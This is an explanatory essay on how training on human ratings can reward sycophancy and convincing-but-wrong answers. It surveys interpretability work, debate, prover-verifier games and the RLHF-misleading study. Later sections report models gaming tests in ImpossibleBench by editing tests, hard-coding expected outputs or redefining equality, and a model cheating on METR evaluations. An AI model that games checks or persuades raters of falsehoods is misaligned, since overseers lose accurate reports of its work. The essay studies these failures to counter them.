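Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass each token through the same fixed stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). An honest answer and a rater-pleasing answer of the same length therefore use about the same computation, and ordinary training gives no advantage to a policy that could have finished sooner.

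A model's depth limits what it can compute in one pass, so a policy that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide can't produce its answer in that pass. If simulating a rater takes more consecutive steps than translating, there should be questions on which only the honest policy fits within the limit. But a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can get around the limit, because intermediate results pass through the layers again with each new token.

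If developers subtract a small amount from the reward for each reasoning token, a policy that uses more tokens loses more reward. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a perfect rater-pleasing policy earned 0.05 points more per question than an honest one. If it also needed 1,900 more tokens per answer, a penalty of about 0.000026 points per token would cancel that advantage. The same penalty would put the honest policy at a disadvantage wherever finding the truth takes more tokens than composing something plausible.

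So far there is little evidence that sycophantic reasoning is longer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with and without a hint that the user or an expert favoured a particular answer. The hint barely changed the length of the reasoning. In such cases, a length penalty would do almost nothing to discourage sycophancy.

A length penalty might even do harm. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made five of the six models they tested less sycophantic on factual questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly, the model adopted the suggestion 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 8 percent with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its rate rose from 8 to 17 percent with reasoning. The study used older models and did not train any with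 a length penalty, but its results suggest that pressure to reason less could make models more likely to abandon correct answers.

The reasoning seems to help decide the outcome. Feng and colleagues tracked the internal preferences of three open models as they reasoned, and found that the reasoning moved those preferences towards the suggested answer in some cases and away from it in others. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes applied to reasoning models at the end of the prompt predicted sycophancy with only 55 to 68 percent accuracy (guessing would give about 50). Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning.

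### Does the sycophantic answer form later?

If a model first computed the correct answer and then needed extra computation to produce one that pleases the user, the sycophantic answer should appear in later layers than the correct one. Researchers can look for this with the logit lens, which uses the model's internal state after each layer to compute the answer it would give if it stopped there.

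Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither answer had a clear lead in the early layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model came to prefer the user's answer if the user had given one, and the correct answer otherwise. With an opinion in the prompt, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion therefore seems to keep that preference from forming, though Wang and colleagues describe it as overriding what the model has learned.

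The logit lens only detects answers in a form that is ready for output, so it could miss earlier steps. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for these steps using questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They copied the model's internal state at the last token, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the state began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. As a control, they gave the correct answer a new letter by swapping the letters of two options, without stating any opinion. In this control, copying the state had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the model retrieves any answer.

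The user's opinion arrives through a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion, although in two other models the opinion was spread over more heads. Later heads then retrieve an answer, and largely the same heads do this whether the answer is the correct one or the user's. So agreeing with the user doesn't require an extra step after finding the correct answer. But Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asks "Are you sure?" and names no alternative, other heads suppress the model's original, correct answer, which is much closer to an override.

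In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register the user's error. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the heads that respond most strongly to false statements are also among those that respond most strongly to a user's false belief. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but left factual accuracy at about 70 percent, so the heads had been helping the model resist the user's false beliefs. An untuned base model showed some of the same overlap, which suggests that a signal an honest policy could reuse exists before training on ratings begins.

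These findings can both be true, because a model can detect that the user's answer is wrong without having retrieved the right one. Pandey also looked for cases where a correct answer forms in the middle layers and is then replaced. This pattern was strong in Gemma-2-2B, weaker in Mistral-7B and absent in Llama-3.1-70B. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and Chen and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, so the order of events in the largest current models remains unknown.

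A later layer does not mean that an answer took more computation, since every layer runs for every token. The tests also make it unusually easy to please the user, because the prompt includes the user's preferred answer. The human simulator in the vault example has to infer from a video what a viewer would believe, and the case for a speed prior assumes that this inference is slow. When people state their opinion as they ask the question, predicting what they will approve can take less computation than checking whether they are right.

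## Tasks on which looking right is cheaper than being right

When a rater has already stated an opinion, a policy can easily please them by agreeing with it. But raters usually form their opinion by checking the answer, so a wrong answer pleases them only if it passes the check. How hard it is for a wrong answer to pass depends on the task.

### Two separate comparisons

Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing one. Because of this difference, called the verification-generation gap, people often expect ratings to reward correct answers. But training also depends on whether it takes less work to produce a correct answer or a wrong one that passes the check.

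Suppose a model has to multiply two 900-digit numbers, which takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school. A rater can check the answer by casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by nine and only requires adding up about 3,600 digits. This catches eight in nine random errors. But if the model has learned how the rater checks, it can write any 1,799 digits and then add a final digit that makes the remainders match. This wrong answer always passes, and producing it takes less than a hundredth of the work of multiplying.

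The rater can prevent this by waiting for the answer, then picking a random ten-digit prime and comparing remainders after division by that prime instead. Any wrong answer would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and the check would still take far less work than the multiplication. The verification-generation gap is wide with either check, but only the first makes it easy to look right without being right.

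Looking right can take as much work as being right, even when the answer is hard to check. If a model has just read a 200-page court judgment and is asked who won, a rater who hasn't read the judgment would have to find the ruling to check the answer, but the model saves no work by naming the wrong party.

### When correctness pays more

Suppose a share p of a model's answers are correct, a share w are wrong but convincing, and the rest are obviously wrong, so the rater always rejects them. If the rater approves correct answers at a rate a and convincing wrong ones at a rate c, the average approval is

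p·a + w·c

Now suppose the same amount of training could turn some of the obvious failures either into correct answers, raising p by Δp, or into convincing wrong ones, raising w by Δw. The first change adds a·Δp to the average approval and the second adds c·Δw. Improving correctness therefore pays more when

Δp / Δw > c / a

If a is 0.95 and c is 0.05, training would have to produce more than 19 convincing wrong answers for every correct one before seeming correct earned more reward than being correct. If c is 0.60, about 1.6 would be enough.

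The order in which a model learns also matters, because a model that has already learned to be convincing may gain little more from being correct. Turning a convincing wrong answer into a correct one adds only a − c, which is 0.35 when c is 0.60 and 0.05 when c is 0.90.

The formula also shows why a rater's false positive rate can rise during training even if the rater gets no worse. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 10 are wrong but convincing, and 40 are obviously wrong. If c is 0.60, the rater approves 6 of the 50 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 12 percent. If training makes the other 40 convincing too, the rate rises to 60 percent. Developers who test their raters only on answers from the base policy will underestimate how many wrong answers the raters would approve later.

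### Sorting tasks

The table applies the second comparison to six tasks, assuming that the model is able to do them. ("When the correct answer is out of reach" covers tasks it can't do.)

| Task | How the rater checks | What a convincing wrong answer requires | Cheaper for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | A valid proof of a statement that doesn't mean what people wanted | Usually being right |
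| Code with thorough tests | Thousands of varied, hidden cases | Code that handles nearly all of them | Being right |
| Code with few tests | Three known cases | Code that returns the three expected results | Looking right |
| Summary of a long document | Reading the summary and looking up a few passages | Omissions or changes of emphasis that the rater doesn't look up | Often about equal |
| Literature review | Reading for sense and checking a few citations | The right names and plausible links between them | Looking right |
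| Advice with results years later | Judging whether it sounds sensible | A plausible recommendation | Looking right |

How hard an answer is to check can depend as much on its form as on its subject. *LLM verification* (2025) lists the soundness of a human-written proof as hard to verify, but a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, makes it easy. *LLM verification* also lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it does everything its specification requires as hard. A policy can exploit this difference when there are few tests. If it knows the only three test cases, it can write three lines that recognize the inputs and return the expected outputs. Writing a working program becomes the easier way to pass when there are ten thousand hidden cases.

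A summary is a less clear case, because the model has to read the document whether its summary is correct or only looks correct. Raters who like a tidy story may still reward a summary that leaves out the awkward parts, but leaving them out saves the model no work. A correct literature review takes much more work than one that only looks correct, because the model has to read the papers and reconcile their findings. In a test by Huang and colleagues, specialists judging AI-written research reports probably approved between a quarter and two fifths of the false claims.

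Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an example of the last row. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. A rater who has to decide the same day can only judge how reasonable the proposal sounds, so a and c are nearly equal for any plausible advice.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes the final answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. Someone has to write the key or the tests beforehand, and the key has to be right.

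### Is checking usually easier than producing?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was arguing that people could judge what AI systems contribute to research, including AI safety research.

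In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the idea that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He argued that people get this intuition from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords, where a solution is by definition easy to check. His counterexample was writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

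Several commenters on the post replied that a checker doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the checker can send it back and ask for a clearer one or a proof. Another example in the comments was the product of two large primes. Checking that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard unless whoever made the number also supplies the primes.

Rejecting answers that are hard to follow lowers both approval rates in the formula, but it can lower c, the rate for convincing wrong answers, much more than a, the rate for correct ones. If a falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and c from 0.60 to 0.10, it takes seven convincing wrong answers instead of 1.6 to earn as much approval as one correct answer. However, the rater now rejects 30 percent of correct answers, probably including many of the most original.

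Wentworth answered that asking for a clearer version is less promising when someone is searching for answers that fool the checker. Training on ratings creates this pressure even if nobody intends it, because it reinforces any wrong answers that raters approve. He also pointed to claims about every possible case, such as the claim that a piece of software has no security flaws. The checker has to look everywhere, because an attacker needs to hide only one flaw.

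In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth extended the argument to ordinary purchases. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. For example, a desk and chair may hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes later, and the buyer may not connect it to the furniture. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

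One commenter objected that these flaws would count against Christiano only if building a better chair were easier than noticing what was wrong with the old one. That's fair, because checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. But manufacturers respond to what buyers notice, however hard it would be for buyers to build their own chairs. Training on ratings likewise rewards what raters notice, so Wentworth's point about unnoticed flaws matters more to which policy is rewarded more than whether checking is easier than producing. It doesn't follow that most flaws go unnoticed. Another commenter said that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good features, and nobody in the discussion had counted how often flaws went unnoticed.

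Wei makes a claim about training directly. His "verifier's law" holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse

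The fourth condition, which Wei calls low noise, decides whether training favours correctness. If a check is quick and easy to run but misses many wrong answers, training gets plenty of feedback, but much of it rewards answers that pass the check without being correct. Wei's evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers set for them. He adds that a benchmark which failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so we can infer little from this record about tasks like the last two in the table.

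### Letting two models argue

A rater may judge better after hearing the case against an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who couldn't read it chose between them. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, and judges were told to trust only those. In a comparison set-up called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

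| Share of correct judgements | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. They sampled several arguments and kept the one that a preference model, without access to the story, expected the judge to find most convincing, whether or not it was true. More persuasive debaters still made the judges more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. With consultants, the selection helped wrong answers more, so the judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

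An ordinary rating is closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody argues against the answer. Optimizing for approval can therefore favour truth or falsehood, depending on whether the rater hears a rebuttal. This result comes from model judges, and Khan and colleagues selected among arguments without training the debaters' weights, so it is less certain that humans would judge more accurately after longer optimization.

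Debate also depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't check. Even with them, human judges sometimes picked the wrong answer, most often because the debater with the correct one had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Earlier attempts had worse results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't help judges answer hard reading questions in limited time, and in 2023 Michael and colleagues got no positive results with models as debaters.

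### Training solutions to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check, since rewarding only correctness can make them harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the model before training.

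Their remedy uses two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that scores them, and repeats two steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

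The sneaky solutions then become part of the verifier's training data for the next round. In terms of the formula, the method keeps looking for wrong answers with a high c and trains the verifier to reject them.

Over several rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The helpful role became more accurate, and by the end the contractors could judge its solutions as accurately as they judged the original model's. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the solution.

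The method worked with verifiers whose initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when that fraction was a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

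Another of their experiments is closer to RLHF. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, and continued each round until fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct. The prover could already solve many of these problems, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its shift to wrong answers. Retraining the verifier on the new mistakes generally delayed this drop in correctness in later rounds, and some verifiers became robust enough that it didn't happen within 8,000 training steps. The retraining required knowing the correct answer to every problem. It also didn't measurably help human judges, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that their test of this was a pilot with design flaws.

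### Critics that point out mistakes

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the prover-verifier study, explains the appeal of critics in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily check whether a possible bug is real once a critic points it out. A claimed security flaw can be even easier to check, because someone can try to exploit it.

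The more recent evidence is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' study, challenges from AI systems helped specialists correct most of their mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, some versions of the fact-checking assistant misled people when the assistant was wrong, but the version that showed only the evidence did not.

A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* noted that confirming each fault a critic finds may be easy, but it doesn't show there are no others. Suppose a critic exposes 80 percent of a model's initial convincing wrong answers. If raters had approved 60 percent of these answers, they now approve 12 percent. But the surviving answers contain faults the critic misses, and training on approval makes those faults more common. If the model eventually makes only mistakes of that kind, raters will again approve 60 percent of its wrong answers. Developers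 can retrain the critic, as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier, but only if they have another way to discover what it missed.

### Tests that reject correct work

A low a weakens the reward for being right, as a high c does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects, shows how this can happen even when a program does the checking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a change to the code has to pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI already knew that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions, and it meant Verified to fix this.

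In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working code. If each of those tests rejected every solution except the original programmer's, a model that always wrote correct code in its own way could score at most about 84 percent. The true maximum is probably higher, because a flawed test may still accept some independent solutions. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over the previous six months, so models may have been closer to the maximum than their scores suggested.

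The Decoder reported that some tests required particular implementation details from the programmer's original fix, and others checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. A model can't work out such details from the task, but it may be able to remember them. OpenAI found that three leading models, including GPT-5.2, had memorized some of the original fixes. A model that recalls the original fix passes a flawed task, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. If developers used such tests as a training reward, they would reward models for guessing what the test checks.

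### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

Nobody has to follow the argument in the formal proofs. A mathematician does have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, which are usually much shorter than the proof, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Experts have to check the other manuscripts line by line. If there are 300 of these and each takes a specialist a week, checking them all would take one person about six years.

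*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this kind of review won't scale as AI-written arguments go further beyond what people can do, which makes the need for formal proofs more urgent. The argument comes in an addendum about a May 2026 OpenAI report on a model that had disproved a geometry conjecture. The post's author drew this conclusion from the result without understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics.

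In training, a Lean proof would also get no reward for sounding convincing, while an informal proof would get approval if the reviewer found no mistake. With a mixed collection, mathematicians could measure how much this matters by reviewing a random sample of the informal proofs and then trying to formalize them. They could estimate c from how often reviewers had approved a proof that turned out to contain a serious error.

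## When the correct answer is out of reach

Often the model can't do the task because it lacks a fact, a skill, or the document the question is about, or because the question has no answer. An honest policy would then say that it doesn't know, or offer a guess and call it one, but a rater-pleasing policy can still give a convincing answer.

When the correct answer is out of reach, training can't raise p, the share of correct answers in the earlier formula for average approval. It can then raise approval of definite answers only by replacing obviously wrong answers with convincing wrong ones.

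### Eight wrong answers

A common form of reinforcement learning samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a question it can't solve. The rater approves three, which earn 1 point each, and rejects five, which earn nothing. The average is 0.375, so each approved answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each rejected answer −0.375. Since all eight are wrong, correctness can't explain the difference. Training reinforces whatever led the rater to approve those three, which might be that they cite a source or avoid the mistake this rater looks for first.

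If a correct answer replaces one of the rejected ones and the rater approves it, the average rises to 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of +0.5, but so does each of the three convincing wrong answers, so three quarters of the upward push still goes to wrong answers. If the rater never distinguishes between these four answers and they start out equally likely, the model will end up correct about a quarter of the time.

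The table adds two other ways of grading the same answers. In the third row, the rater approves correct answers 95 percent of the time and convincing wrong ones 60 percent of the time. That row's figures are averages. In the last two rows, an answer key replaces the rater.

| | Correct answer | Convincing wrong answers | Obviously wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight wrong answers, rater | none | +0.625 | −0.375 |
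| One correct answer, rater approves it | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| One correct answer, rater is somewhat discerning | +0.61 | +0.26 | −0.34 |
| Eight wrong answers, answer key | none | 0 | 0 |
| One correct answer, answer key | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

If answers are scored with an answer key, a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on the model because every advantage is zero, but if a rater scores them, the same group trains the model to be convincing. Even a somewhat discerning rater can favour the correct answer only when the group contains one. A model that is right 10 percent of the time produces at least one correct answer in 57 percent of groups of eight, compared with only 8 percent for a model that is right 1 percent of the time.

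### Training on long stories and short tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote programs to solve set problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

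The researchers trained small open models, with about 7 billion parameters, using three different rewards:

- **Questions, task-specific reward:** a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments about such questions, taken from Khan and colleagues' debate study.
- **Questions, general reward:** a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.
- **Programs:** 1 point for passing the two easiest tests, and otherwise nothing.

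The programming reward used two tests and was meant to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, judged answers to questions about a passage. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, while reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

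| Change after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluator error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved with any of the three rewards. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

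With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If about half of the answers were correct throughout, evaluators must have not only approved more wrong answers but also rejected about one correct answer in ten that they would previously have approved.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question, both for answers from the model before RLHF and for answers from the model after it. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the reward.

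The evaluators' comments give some idea of what changed. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more relevant to its choice. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program passed 58 percent of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

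Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the persuasiveness, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran this experiment's question-answering code with the general reward, intending to build on the work. The reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model almost always chose the same letter. In some runs the model answered A about 98 percent of the time, and in others it almost always answered B.

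The likely reason was that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage.

If a model used the shortened passages perfectly and guessed when they didn't contain enough information, it would get about 57 percent of the questions right, only about 5 points more than the model got before RLHF. The reward model also had no passage to check answers against. Training could therefore improve the arguments much more easily than the answers, as in the example of eight wrong answers.

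Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, and used prompts to tell the reward model which quotations matched the passage. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

To separate the effect of the missing text from the other changes, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The difference between 50 and 72 percent is strong evidence that access to the passage matters.

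But this time accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone can't explain the fall in the original experiment. The older model or the prompts may have contributed. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) entirely to the missing information, which is more than this test supports. They counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, but a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance has also learned to score better without getting more answers right.

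They did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward or retrain the model on programs, so it is unknown how often people would approve wrong answers from the repaired model. They found that the programming set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

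The original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that a person with little time can't check a long document either, and that companies with less computing power may have the same problem because popular training software often shortens texts. But their original paper did not mention these limits, and the human evaluators did have the passage. Raters' lack of time is a reason to limit what the reward model sees, but not to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer.

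Together, the two papers support only the narrower claim that training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct when the model can't find the answer and the grader can't check it. When both have the document, training with a reward model fitted to general human preferences can make the model much more accurate. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how often standard training on annotators' ratings rewards misleading people, though they don't dispute that human feedback can do so.

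### When to guess and when to abstain

Many tests give a model no reason to admit that it can't find an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

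Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because no pattern connects them to people. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the theory in the paper behind OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. The post adds that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable. A model can still avoid false answers to such questions by abstaining.

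Taking points off for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Let q be the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is correct, and let L be the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model abstain whenever its confidence is below some threshold t, the grader sets

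L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A grader can create the same incentive without penalising wrong answers by giving t points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it, much as students guess more in exams that don't penalise mistakes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

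A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models from late 2025. They tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 percent. But when each wrong answer lost a point, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it removed many false answers.

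Telling the models about the penalty helped, but with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The study tested finished models and did not train any with these penalties. Its evidence bears on training only indirectly, through developers' use of test scores to decide which models and methods to keep.

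The threshold also assumes that the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose instead that a rater approves correct answers 95 percent of the time and convincing wrong ones 60 percent of the time, and that abstaining earns t points. A convincing answer then has an expected reward of

0.95 · q + 0.60 · (1 − q)

Even an answer with no chance of being right earns 0.60, so if the credit for abstaining is lower than that, answering always earns more. A credit of 0.75 should make the model abstain when its confidence is below 75 percent, but with this rater the threshold is only 43 percent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and the rater approves 70 percent of them, the threshold drops to 20 percent. Rewarding "I don't know" therefore works less well on tasks that are harder for raters to check.

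### Programming tasks with contradictory tests

It is hard to tell from a passing program whether a model solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tasks impossible to pass honestly. It takes tasks from two programming benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. One version of each task changes a single expected result, and the other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

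The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected result and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On shorter tasks from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 percent of those with one changed expected result.

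Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or that counted how often the test had called a function and used the count to choose its answer. A few redefined equality between values so that every comparison succeeded.

More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating also depended on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 percent of the time under looser instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On SWE-bench, cheating fell only from 66 to 54 percent.

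Giving models a way to stop made a larger difference there. In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues instead let models end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. The two OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to give up.

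These tests used finished models, which lost no reward by flagging a task, but in training they could. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times, cheats successfully three times and flags it five times. If only passing the tests earns a point, each cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each honest flag −0.375. Developers could avoid this by rewarding flags, but unless they knew which tasks were impossible, the model could earn the reward by flagging tasks that are merely hard. Some tests reject correct work by accident, as in SWE-bench Verified.

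Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and avoided most of that loss, but didn't stop other forms of cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating can also make it unclear what a model is able to do. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

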